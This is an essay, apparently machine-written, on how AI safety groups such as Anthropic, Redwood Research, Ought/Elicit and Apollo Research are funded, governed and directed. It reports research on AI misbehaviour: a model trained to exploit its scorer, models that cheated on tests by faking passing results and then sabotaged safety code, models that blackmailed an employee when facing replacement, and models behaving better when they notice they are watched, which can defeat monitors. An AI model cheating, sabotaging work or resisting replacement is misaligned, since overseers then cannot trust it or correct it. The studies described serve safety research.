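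In March 2023, Anthropic published its reasons for building frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. It argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, because a model cannot deceive its testers until it understands what they are looking for. Some safety methods also need a capable model. Anthropic had trained models to criticise and rewrite their own answers according to written principles, which works only if the model understands the principles. Methods that work on small models may also fail on large ones.

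If all this is right, a safety group needs frontier models. Training them costs far more than donors were offering in 2021, but a company could raise the money from investors and later from customers. Connor Leahy made a similar argument for Conjecture's large models, but he planned to keep up with the field without leading it.

The argument is stronger for large models than for the very largest. A group that trained models a year behind the best could still study many of the same dangers while spending less and putting less pressure on its rivals. But it would find new problems a year after the leaders had released products with those problems. Researchers can also pay for access to other companies' models, but they usually cannot look inside those models or change their training.

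### Research that used this access

Anthropic tested the value of such access in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model with the hidden goal of earning high scores from the automated scoring system used in its training by exploiting that system's known mistakes. Four teams that didn't know the goal then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its inner workings and training data all found the goal, while the fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, failed.

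The result supports the claim that outsiders with ordinary paid access may miss things, though four teams are a small sample and the researchers had planted the goal themselves. The successful teams' tools included the sparse autoencoder, a method that Conjecture's researchers had helped to start in 2022.

A November 2025 study depended even more on being done inside a large developer. Anthropic's researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program report that it has passed its tests when it has not. They then trained the model on real tasks from Claude's training, choosing ones where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to help write code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

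The researchers also found a simple remedy. If the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated but mostly did not go on to other bad behaviour. They attributed this to the model no longer learning to connect cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules. Anthropic began using the remedy when training Claude. An outside group could have tried the same experiment on a smaller model with invented tasks, but it would not have known whether the problem arose in the training companies actually use.

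Anthropic also developed filters that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. In a January 2025 test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Running them took about 24% more computing, which is a lot for a company with millions of users. A new version in January 2026 needed far less extra computing, partly because it read signals from inside the model. It refused only 0.05% of real requests, counting both correct and mistaken refusals. Aligned AI had tested its own filter on other companies' chatbots, so it could not have used such signals. Both companies' filters mainly guard against misuse.

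Only part of Anthropic's alignment research depended on owning a frontier model. In one well-known experiment from June 2025, its researchers placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional office where the models faced replacement, and many of them tried to blackmail an employee. Anyone with paid access to the models could have run it. The company funded a large amount of alignment research, but its spending on other things grew much faster.

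### From holding back to leading

Anthropic finished the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It used Claude for safety research but did not release it to the public. In the March 2023 statement, Anthropic said it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities, and had since begun releasing it because the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

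Many people concerned about AI safety took this to mean that Anthropic would stay just behind the frontier. Some said the company's leaders had told them so in conversation. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests, and critics accused the company of breaking a promise. Others replied that it had never published one. Both may be right, since a private assurance can persuade donors, investors and new employees without binding anyone.

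Holding Claude back may not have slowed the race much. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to release ChatGPT partly because of rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, Claude, while still unreleased, helped to prompt one of the field's most important product launches. In 2022, a reader had raised the same worry about Conjecture, that a model could spur competitors without being released.

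Anthropic became openly competitive in 2023. TechCrunch obtained a document in which the company asked investors for money to train a model ten times more capable than the strongest one then available. Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. That prediction is a strong argument for investing, but it also gives every other developer a reason to go faster.

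Anthropic's investors changed too. Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, led the next funding round in May 2023, and one of its partners, Yasmin Razavi, joined the board. Anthropic announced improvements to its chatbot and to its service for companies building on its models. Google and Amazon agreed that year to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic, and both also sell it computing power.

By late 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading AI developers, along with OpenAI and Google. Its model Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend on an index that combines many tests. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimated that the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

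The business had grown as quickly. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest such offering ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin (2026) calculated in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the company was worth more than $2 trillion at the first day's opening price. The price had fallen to just over $97 by the close.

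### The reply to the critics

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is probably coming whatever the company does, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. From there they can study the strongest models, advise governments with authority and set an example that competitors feel they have to follow. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months.

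The reply assumes that other developers would have moved about as fast without Anthropic, which is hard to test. OpenAI and Google were already training larger models in 2021, and OpenAI had raised far more money. But Anthropic took experienced researchers from OpenAI, gave investors another company to fund and, if the report about ChatGPT is correct, led OpenAI to release it sooner. Even a small effect on the whole field could outweigh a good deal of safety research, because every developer would have less time to solve the same problems.

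It also matters whether a careful developer at the frontier would stop if it saw danger. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down. But Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the public offering documents. The company was willing to have outside evaluators work within it, but wanted the rest of the industry to accept the other limits too.

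This makes sense because if one of several equally strong developers stops, the others continue and the careful one loses its influence. But the others can reason the same way. A developer that will slow down only when everyone does is one more competitor until there is an agreement, though it may also make one easier to reach.

### The estimate of faster progress

Anthropic's models now help build their successors by writing code and running experiments. Each advance could therefore speed up the next, which is one of the things alignment researchers fear most, because people might not have enough time to check each new model. Mowshowitz read the offering documents as making this the core of the company's business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed.

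METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 measuring the effect. It examined internal results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

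METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On a simple reading, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Most of the tests have clear right answers, and progress on open-ended work may be slower. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but removing it would also protect the company's lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered.

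Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than more computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

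At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier Anthropic had published a safety document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety document concerns only that model, while the 10 November statement concerns the company's future.

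In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, and thought an earlier warning might have been justified. Anthropic wrote the threshold and also decides when it has been reached, so outside evaluators can disagree only if the company gives them access. Anthropic gave METR access, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions two weeks before a record sale of shares.

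### Who controls Anthropic

Conjecture's only director was its chief executive. Anthropic's founders gave some of their power to an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's documents for the October 2026 filing describe five classes of shares.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Right to a share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
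| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

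The trust therefore chooses most of the directors. The founders decide who fills the remaining seats and almost everything else that shareholders vote on. Ordinary shareholders can attend meetings and vote, but Anthropic warned them that they generally could not affect the result. Amazon and Google, which supply money and computing, have almost no votes.

The founders secured their share of the votes late. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the arrangement before the public offering. New shares cannot dilute the founders' votes, and the arrangement is stronger than the ten-vote shares that founders of other companies often hold. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. With ten votes per share, they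 would have a bare majority of the votes now and about 17% after their donations.

Those donations could become a large source of money for alignment research. At the first day's closing price, 80% of the founders' shares would be worth about $130 billion, roughly a thousand times what the FTX Future Fund had awarded by mid-2022. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. But the share price may fall, and the pledges do not commit the founders to spend the money on AI safety.

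The founders' share lapses after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven belong to the company that holds it. If most of them cannot agree on a vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's share has no end date, but Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust can therefore resist investors better than it can resist founders and employees, though employees who joined because of the mission might refuse to help the founders abandon it.

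In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security research institute, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governing body for a company but not like one chosen to judge AI safety. A trustee who is not an expert can take advice, but much of it would come from Anthropic's own staff.

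Because Anthropic is a PBC, its directors may also turn down the highest bidder, as the MPower ruling confirmed. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said that Twitter's directors had no such freedom when Elon Musk made his very high offer in 2022, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's founders could also block such a sale with their own votes. No law or share class specifies how much profit the directors should give up for the public benefit, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought the real test would come when that benefit became costly.

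### What came from the company form and what from the frontier

Conjecture, Aligned AI and Encultured AI all took investors' money, and none of them trained a frontier model, so selling shares does not by itself lead a safety group to build one. OpenAI, by contrast, began as a nonprofit, decided to build the strongest models, and then created its capped-profit company to pay for them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors because they wanted to work at the frontier.

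Much of what critics dislike would result from frontier work under any form of ownership. A charity with $100 billion could also alarm its rivals, attract researchers to the field and use its models to speed up its own research. METR's estimate of what happens when strong models help build stronger ones does not depend on who owns the lab. Conjecture's leaders took a similar view of the large labs in their 2023 reply to critics.

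The for-profit form let Anthropic stay at the frontier year after year. No donor has paid for a leading developer on this scale. It also made customers more important than investors. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, because its products brought in so much. Its safety researchers have strong models to study as long as those products sell, so the commercial success that supports their research also creates product pressure.

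The need to sell became harder to escape as Anthropic ordered more computing. Rijo reports that by November 2026 it had committed to $895.4 billion of computing, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It had also gone from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing. The founders can outvote every shareholder, but if they decided that the next model was too dangerous to release, the company would still owe its suppliers for the computers it had ordered to train and run it.

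## Redwood Research and Ought: two groups that began as nonprofits

Conjecture's founders once named Redwood Research as the organisation closest to theirs in spirit. Redwood started in Berkeley, California, in 2021, hired mostly from the effective altruism movement and ran experiments on language models. Unlike Conjecture, it was a nonprofit funded by grants, so its first two years give some idea of what Conjecture might have done without investors. Ought, an older nonprofit, turned its main project into a company in 2023.

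### Redwood's grants

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totaling $9.42 million to Redwood in 2021, and another $10.7 million in August 2022 for the next 18 months. Including about $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Redwood had received a little over $21 million by early 2023, about twice what Conjecture raised in 2022.

Connor Leahy had said that grantmakers were not generally interested in giving an eight-figure sum to an unproven team. Redwood had little to show when it received its first $9.42 million, so at least one grantmaker would give nearly that much to a team it trusted. Redwood was unusually well placed to earn that trust because one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on its board, and well-known alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, publicly endorsed it at its launch. Conjecture's founders lacked such close ties, and the same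 circle of funders mostly turned them down in 2022.

About 94% of Redwood's money came from Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund promised a further $6.6 million but collapsed before paying it. The two funders were not very independent of each other, because Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the 2021 grants for Open Philanthropy, went on to run the Future Fund. Redwood could absorb the loss partly because its 18-month grant was only three months old.

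Roughly a third of the $21 million went to Constellation, an office of about 30,000 square feet that Redwood ran for several AI safety groups. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked there too, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space. The other $14 million or so funded Redwood's own work.

### From injury filters to interpretability

In August 2021, Redwood began its first big project, trying to make a language model that would never continue a story with somebody getting hurt. The researchers trained a second model, a classifier, to reject such continuations. They then used adversarial training, in which contractors looked for violent passages that the classifier let through, and the researchers added these to its training data and repeated the process. Preventing fictional injuries was a stand-in for preventing a rare disaster that is hard to define exactly.

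The training doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool that suggested changes and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But Redwood had wanted failures so rare that nobody could find one, and its staff still found some by sampling stories at random. In September 2022 they wrote that they had fallen well short of their target.

By then Redwood had moved on to interpretability. Its best-known study examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, and the researchers traced the answer to 26 of them. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others keep the model from choosing the repeated name, and a third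 group copies the remaining name. When the researchers disabled the copying heads, other heads partly took over, so simply switching parts off could have failed to reveal what the copying heads normally did.

Redwood also developed causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations like this one. Suppose a researcher thinks that one part of a model records only whether a name has appeared twice. The researcher replaces that part's activity with its activity on another sentence in which a different name appears twice. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before. A large drop in performance means the part was also doing something else. An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong, for example if two errors cancel out.

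### Was the research worth the money?

In March 2023 anonymous critics published an assessment of Redwood, the first in a series that later covered Conjecture. They thought Redwood had done some useful research, but much less than it should have with its budget. Machine-learning conferences had accepted only two of its papers. The critics considered the indirect-object study no more impressive than work done mainly by two independent researchers, or a paper by two doctoral students.

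A commenter pointed out that even if one good paper from a $20 million organisation is no better than one from two students, the organisation's total output could still justify its total cost. To judge that, a funder would have to compare all of Redwood's work with what the same money could have bought elsewhere.

The critics made one such comparison, with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a university group that received about $3 million a year. They estimated that Redwood received 3.5 times as much and did not think its output was 3.5 times better. But the 2022 grant covered 18 months, and about a third of it went to Constellation. That leaves about $4.8 million a year for Redwood's own work, or 1.6 times the Berkeley group's budget. The two groups also had similar numbers of people working on catastrophic risks from AI. On these figures Redwood was more expensive, since it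 paid engineers several times what a doctoral student earns, but the gap was much smaller than the critics estimated.

The critics also thought Redwood should have foreseen that its first project would fail, because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to make image classifiers resist deliberate attacks. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that anyone can tell such a story about an ambitious project after it fails, and that judging research this way would make any ambitious programme look bad early on. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but spent several months on approaches it could have ruled out in one or two. A few months later, Conjecture's defenders made a similar case for tolerating failures.

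Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, agreed that the output was too low. He thought his most important mistake had been expanding too quickly, before Redwood had worked out what kind of research it wanted to produce and shown that it could produce it reliably. The research team grew to 15 people, then fell back to ten by March 2023 after several rounds of layoffs and other departures. Redwood had also brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a short interpretability programme, although it did not plan to pursue that line of research for much longer. The critics reported burnout, dismissals with little warning and trial periods of up to four months. Thomas wrote that he felt bad that rapid growth had contributed to people's unexpectedly bad experiences.

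Redwood had no investors pushing it to grow quickly. Open Philanthropy gave it nearly $10 million at the start, and one commenter thought venture capitalists would have been more careful. A typical startup gets around $2 million for its first year or two, then about $10 million for the next stage once it has something to show. Two Open Philanthropy staff, Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, warned Thomas several times about growing too quickly. He went ahead because he worried that waiting for a clearer plan would mean learning more slowly and turning away people who could contribute.

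The critics doubted that Open Philanthropy could judge Redwood impartially, given the board seat, the shared office and several personal relationships between the two organisations' staff. They thought these ties also gave Redwood less reason to publish, since its main funder could already see its unpublished work. Another commenter replied that large funders normally sit on boards and that the lack of such oversight had been a failure at FTX. A funder who sees the work up close can judge it better than an outsider who reads a few papers, but outsiders then can't tell whether personal ties influenced the next grant.

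Besides publishing papers, Redwood helped other groups hire and get started through its training courses and office. Three employees of ARC Evals, which later became METR, had come through Redwood's programmes, more than from any other source.

### Redwood and Conjecture compared

| | Redwood Research | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Nonprofit | Company |
| Money | About $21 million in grants by March 2023, a third of it for a shared office | About $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors |
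| Staff | Up to 15 researchers, ten in March 2023 | Four in late 2021, at least 22 in June 2023 |
| Other work | Office, training courses | Products (about a third of staff), training programmes, policy |
| Early research | Adversarial training, interpretability | Theory of language models, interpretability |
| Direction in 2023 | Moving away from interpretability | Cognitive emulation |

Both groups hired quickly, lost many of their researchers and left interpretability within about two years of starting. So taking investors' money can't fully explain Conjecture's changes of direction. Both groups were also young, had inexperienced managers and worked in a field where nobody knew what would succeed, and those conditions are enough to explain much of what happened.

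Redwood's researchers had a clear advantage in not having to support a product. Conjecture's senior staff spent much of 2022 trying to raise money, while Redwood could rely on one funder that already knew it well. To replace that funder, Redwood would have had to persuade people who did not know it, as Conjecture was trying to do.

The critics preferred Redwood's research, but they wrote before other groups had shown what sparse autoencoders could do. With those results included, it is hard to say which group achieved more. Conjecture helped start the method, which the largest labs adopted for a time, with about half as much money as Redwood. Redwood produced a detailed account of one small ability of one small model, and a stricter way of testing such accounts.

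Redwood and Conjecture differed in more than legal form. They had different founders on different continents, and Redwood's founders already knew the field's main funder. If Leahy had registered Conjecture as a charity, he would still have lacked those connections, and might have had neither the grants nor the investors' $10 million. With only one group of each kind, nobody can separate the effect of legal form from the effects of the people and their connections.

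Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $5.3 million for Redwood, about half the size of the 2022 grant. According to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, Redwood is still a nonprofit and now works on risks from AI systems that deliberately act against their developers. This work includes "AI control", which means safeguards designed to hold even when a system does so. Secure grant funding did not give Redwood's leaders access to the AI companies whose practices they wanted to change, and after their first paper on control they seriously considered closing Redwood and joining those companies, where they could have applied the methods directly.

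### How Ought came to build a product

Ought wanted to use machine learning to help people reason about questions whose answers can't be checked quickly, such as whether a policy will work over several decades. A developer can train a chess program by rewarding it for winning, but can't wait thirty years to find out whether policy advice was good. Ought therefore preferred process-based supervision and wanted people to be able to follow every step of the reasoning. Conjecture's cognitive emulation later resembled this approach. Ought's staff had first studied how well people could solve hard problems by dividing them into small parts.

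Ought gave two reasons for using process supervision. It could make AI useful for tasks like forecasting and policy, where there are no results to train on. Also, a very capable system trained only on results might learn to get good scores in ways its developers would hate, which is harder if somebody checks every step. Ought wanted a working alternative early because it feared that the industry would find it hard to change course once it had settled on training by results.

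That alternative was Elicit, a research assistant. When a user asks a question, Elicit searches for papers, summarises them and sorts the findings into a table, with a language model handling each step as a separate task. If a result looks strange, the user can check the paper it came from. Ought chose researchers as its first users because they already cared about sound methods. In 2021, Ought reported that about 1,500 people were using Elicit each month.

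A reader worried that a tool for better research would also speed up research on AI capabilities. Ought's staff answered that if Elicit was useful enough to matter there, it would be just as useful for safety research, and that they would favour safety researchers, although they were "not doing this very well today". Being equally useful to both fields does not fully address the worry. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool makes 20,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers 10% more productive. The ratio between them stays the same, but capabilities research gains the equivalent of 2,000 people and safety research 100, and governments have less time to react. Ought therefore needed to favour safety researchers for Elicit to do more good than harm.

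The same reader suggested that Ought pay less attention to commercial success. Ought replied that as a nonprofit it had no obligation to make a successful product, though it thought a widely used one would do the most good. In August 2022 it was experimenting with user donations and considering commercial spin-offs, such as a service for organisations wanting to run Elicit on their own documents.

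### Elicit becomes a company

By September 2023 Elicit had more than 200,000 monthly users. That month Ought sold the intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit, and most of Ought's staff moved there. The new company raised $9 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Fifty Years. Elicit said its other investors included a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

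Ought (2023) explained that the change would let Elicit raise money and grow. Its board also considered the sale a good financial decision for the nonprofit, which received shares in the company. The size of Ought's stake is not public. Three directors with no conflicting interest in the new company (Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt) made the decision, using advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. These safeguards matter because people leaving a charity to run a company have an interest in buying the charity's work cheaply.

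Ought probably moved towards this form because its product had attracted so many users. Each search costs money to run, and a donor who wants to reduce the risks from AI has little reason to pay for 200,000 people's literature reviews. A company could charge those users and point to their number when raising money from investors. Redwood had no product, so it lacked this incentive.

Ought announced only that it held shares in Elicit, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company it created in 2019. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, but might start work again if Elicit returned profits. In the meantime, research that Elicit could not justify to its investors would have to happen elsewhere.

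In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation. Spark Capital, which had also backed Anthropic, was one of the two lead investors. The new investors received about 18% to 22% of the company, depending on whether the valuation included their money. Elicit had now raised $31 million in under two years, more than the $25.4 million Open Philanthropy had granted to Redwood. Elicit had over 400,000 monthly users and planned to expand beyond academic research.

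### Product and safety work by 2026

Elicit expanded into the pharmaceutical industry. Its *What's going on in AI?* (2026), part of an April update to investors, reported agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest drug companies. Health economists at these companies use clinical trials, patient records and comparisons with other treatments to estimate how much good a drug does for its price. Elicit chose the field because its customers can pay and because such estimates are hard to check, which makes them good practice for the difficult decisions Elicit eventually wants to help with.

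Elicit acknowledged in the update that it could not start with problems that lacked "good revenue potential", so it looked for profitable ones that resembled those it cared about. Health economics only partly resembles those problems. Much of the work involves persuading authorities to pay for a drug, and apart from helping with AI-related biological risks, it is not central to managing advanced AI. This product pressure was fairly mild, since the company could still choose a market that used its original methods.

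Those methods also help Elicit sell its software, because drug companies have to show regulators where their evidence came from and so have a commercial reason to want software whose steps people can check. In May 2026 Elicit announced that its tool for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, was traceable and auditable at every step. By December 2025 it had introduced a "Research Agent" for surveying competitors or a field of research, and in September 2026 it added a feature that keeps the agent's analysis up to date as new evidence appears.

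Elicit's safety work is now mostly part of this product. The company divides a difficult task into pieces that are easier to verify, traces claims to their sources and checks whether answers agree with one another. In 2023 Elicit hoped that demonstrating such systems would persuade the large labs to support them, and that systems built this way would eventually dominate the industry. That has not happened. Leading developers have since relied heavily on rewarding models for correct final answers, and Elicit builds on models trained this way. Users can check each step of an Elicit report, but not what happens inside the model that produced that step.

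In the April update, the middle estimate for when AI would match human researchers at the leading labs was around 2030. On that schedule, Elicit has about four years to move from work on drug pricing to work with the governments and AI companies whose decisions it most wants to improve. It plans to automate much of its own work and to hire people to build relationships in those fields sooner than a company normally would. It told investors that this would require a lot more money.

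## The later debate over safety companies, 2023–2026

By the end of 2023, Conjecture had lost many of its interpretability researchers, and Anthropic was competing openly to build the strongest models. People thinking of founding another safety company now had these examples to debate, and much of the debate was about what such a company should sell.

### Apollo Research's warning

While Apollo Research was still a nonprofit, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued online that profitable safety work was possible but hard, because founders had to be sure that what made money also made AI safer. Lee Sharkey co-founded Apollo, which is based in London, after leaving Conjecture. The group tests AI models for scheming, which means appearing to cooperate with people while secretly pursuing another goal.

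He gave two examples of how this could go wrong. In one, founders build a product only to fund safety research, but when they have to choose, they put their best people on the product because the company would close without it. In the other, a group sells evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. The group plans to test the most advanced models because they are the most dangerous, but only a few companies make those. Many other businesses use weaker models and would pay for tests of their own applications, so the group gradually shifts to serving them.

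Hobbhahn worried that each step would look reasonable at the time, since founders can nearly always say that more revenue will help safety later. By the time they notice the drift, some investors may have backed the company only for its product, and some employees may want to work only on that product.

Others agreed that researchers would do better work if they could ignore profit, but replied that somebody else would then have to pay them, and alignment research was short of money. This is a good reply when the alternative is no research, but a weaker one for a founder who could get a grant or a job at a large lab.

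Hobbhahn's examples suggest a way to sort safety companies by what they sell.

| What the company sells | Who pays | Example | How it could drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated product, whose profits pay for research | The public or businesses | Conjecture's transcription service | Staff and money move to the product |
| Research, as a service | Mainly AI developers | Apollo's tests of new models | The few customers also want help with capabilities |
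| Safety tools | Businesses that use AI | Aligned AI's planned software | The tools deal with today's faults and neglect more capable systems |

### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it (Apollo Research, 2026). A separate team would build products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Fifty Years, the venture capital firm that had led Elicit's first funding round, also led Apollo's. The new company bought Apollo's intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer, and donors would still pay for some of the research and policy work.

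In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn (2026) explained why he now thought some products could pass his own test. He expected the first AI systems able to automate AI research to resemble current ones, so tools built for current systems would still be useful. A company that learns to catch an agent leaking passwords could adapt the method to catch one that is scheming. Its customers would also supply real examples of failures, far more than a laboratory could invent.

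Hobbhahn also thought safety research would soon need much more computing power. A group with largely automated experiments might usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing in 2026 or 2027. By comparison, Open Philanthropy granted Redwood $25.4 million over several years. He guessed that investors would provide such sums faster than donors. He did not want to leave the market to founders who cared only about profit, because they would probably wait for failures, and some failures might be too serious to learn from.

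He acknowledged that his case depends on methods carrying over from current systems to more capable ones. Someone who thinks alignment mainly needs new theory should not accept it. He thought theoretical research and most policy work belonged in nonprofits or governments. He also described how a company like his could get "pulled sideways", for example by AI developers who buy safety tests and then offer more money for capability tests or training tasks that make models stronger. He worried about talking himself into such a change.

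Apollo's plan resembles something Hobbhahn had earlier warned about. It would start with companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market. Hobbhahn argues that the lessons will carry over, but Apollo's own research gives some reason for doubt. *Apollo Update May 2026* reported that models appear better aligned when they reason about being watched, and Apollo expected stronger models to get better at noticing when they are. A monitor that works well on careless agents may therefore do much worse on agents that try to hide something.

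The product, Watcher, blocks unwanted actions by coding agents as they happen and lets customers analyse past failures. Apollo promised to publish what the monitoring team learned so that AI developers could improve their own systems. Its other researchers turned to studying how scheming arises in training and made evaluations their second priority. This change came only four months after Apollo became a company, but customers do not seem to have dictated it, since they had been asking for evaluations.

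Apollo also reserved two board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three members at the time, and the second seat will exist only when it has six. Mission directors will therefore hold a third of the votes and cannot block a decision that everyone else supports. Still, Apollo's board has an independent member, which Conjecture's one-person board lacked.

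Another small safety group, Luthien, gave up its nonprofit form in early 2026. It had joined a startup programme that accepted only for-profit companies, and it was still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts. It also found grants too slow because businesses were quickly adopting coding agents. Luthien's reasons had more to do with speed and the programmes open to it than with the size of grants, whereas Conjecture in 2022 had wanted more money than grantmakers would give.

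### AE Studio's case for many more startups

In 2024 AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, argued that the field needed many more companies. Most alignment researchers in its own survey thought the field was not on track to succeed. AE Studio wanted investors, whose money was mostly unavailable to charities, to pay for experiments that existing organisations considered too risky or too expensive. It expected most of the companies to fail but thought a few might be very valuable.

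AE Studio also expected businesses to learn faster. It is hard to tell whether a piece of research brings the whole alignment problem closer to a solution, but a company working on a smaller problem can find out within months whether customers want its answer. AE Studio conceded that customers' opinions are only a substitute for the real goal, and that a method they like may stop working as models improve. It hoped researchers would notice such failures and use them as evidence.

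AE Studio argued that a few safety startups would add very little to capability spillover, because far more people worked on making AI powerful than on making it safe. One of its authors guessed that voluntary restraint slowed capabilities by at most 5% and probably halved progress on safety. If those figures are right, restraint did more harm than good. But they are one person's guess, and they only account for spillover through technical ideas. Anthropic's largest effects on the race probably came from competing with other developers and attracting investors.

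One critic had seen several companies fail because the founders' personal goals conflicted with what they and their boards owed investors, and because they had put off making a business plan. The critic thought any company with a public purpose should be a public benefit corporation (PBC) from the start, so that investors would know what directors might do with their money. AE Studio agreed.

The same critic thought founders too easily adopt the risk tolerance of investors who own shares in many companies. Suppose each of 100 startups has a 2% chance of returning 100 times what investors put in, and otherwise returns nothing. An investor who backs all of them equally doubles their money on average and has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100). A founder has only one company and a 98% chance of failure. AE Studio suggested that founders could own small stakes in one another's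 companies.

That would help the founders financially. The public is already in much the same position as the investor, because it benefits from whichever safety method works. If the failures are harmless, a high failure rate is therefore a better reason for an individual not to found a company than for the field to do without such companies.

AE Studio had an interest in the outcome. It hoped to expand its consulting business into alignment and invited wealthy investors to ask it about safety startups.

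### Can safety pay for itself?

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup programme Y Combinator, founded the Safe AI Fund to invest in safety companies. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he compared AI with air travel and the internet. Passengers board planes without worrying because decades of work have made flying safe, and businesses can use the internet because a $300 billion security industry protects them. He expected AI companies to need the same kind of trust. His fund has invested in a company developing insurance standards for AI agents, another that verifies where a customer's AI computing takes place, and Apollo.

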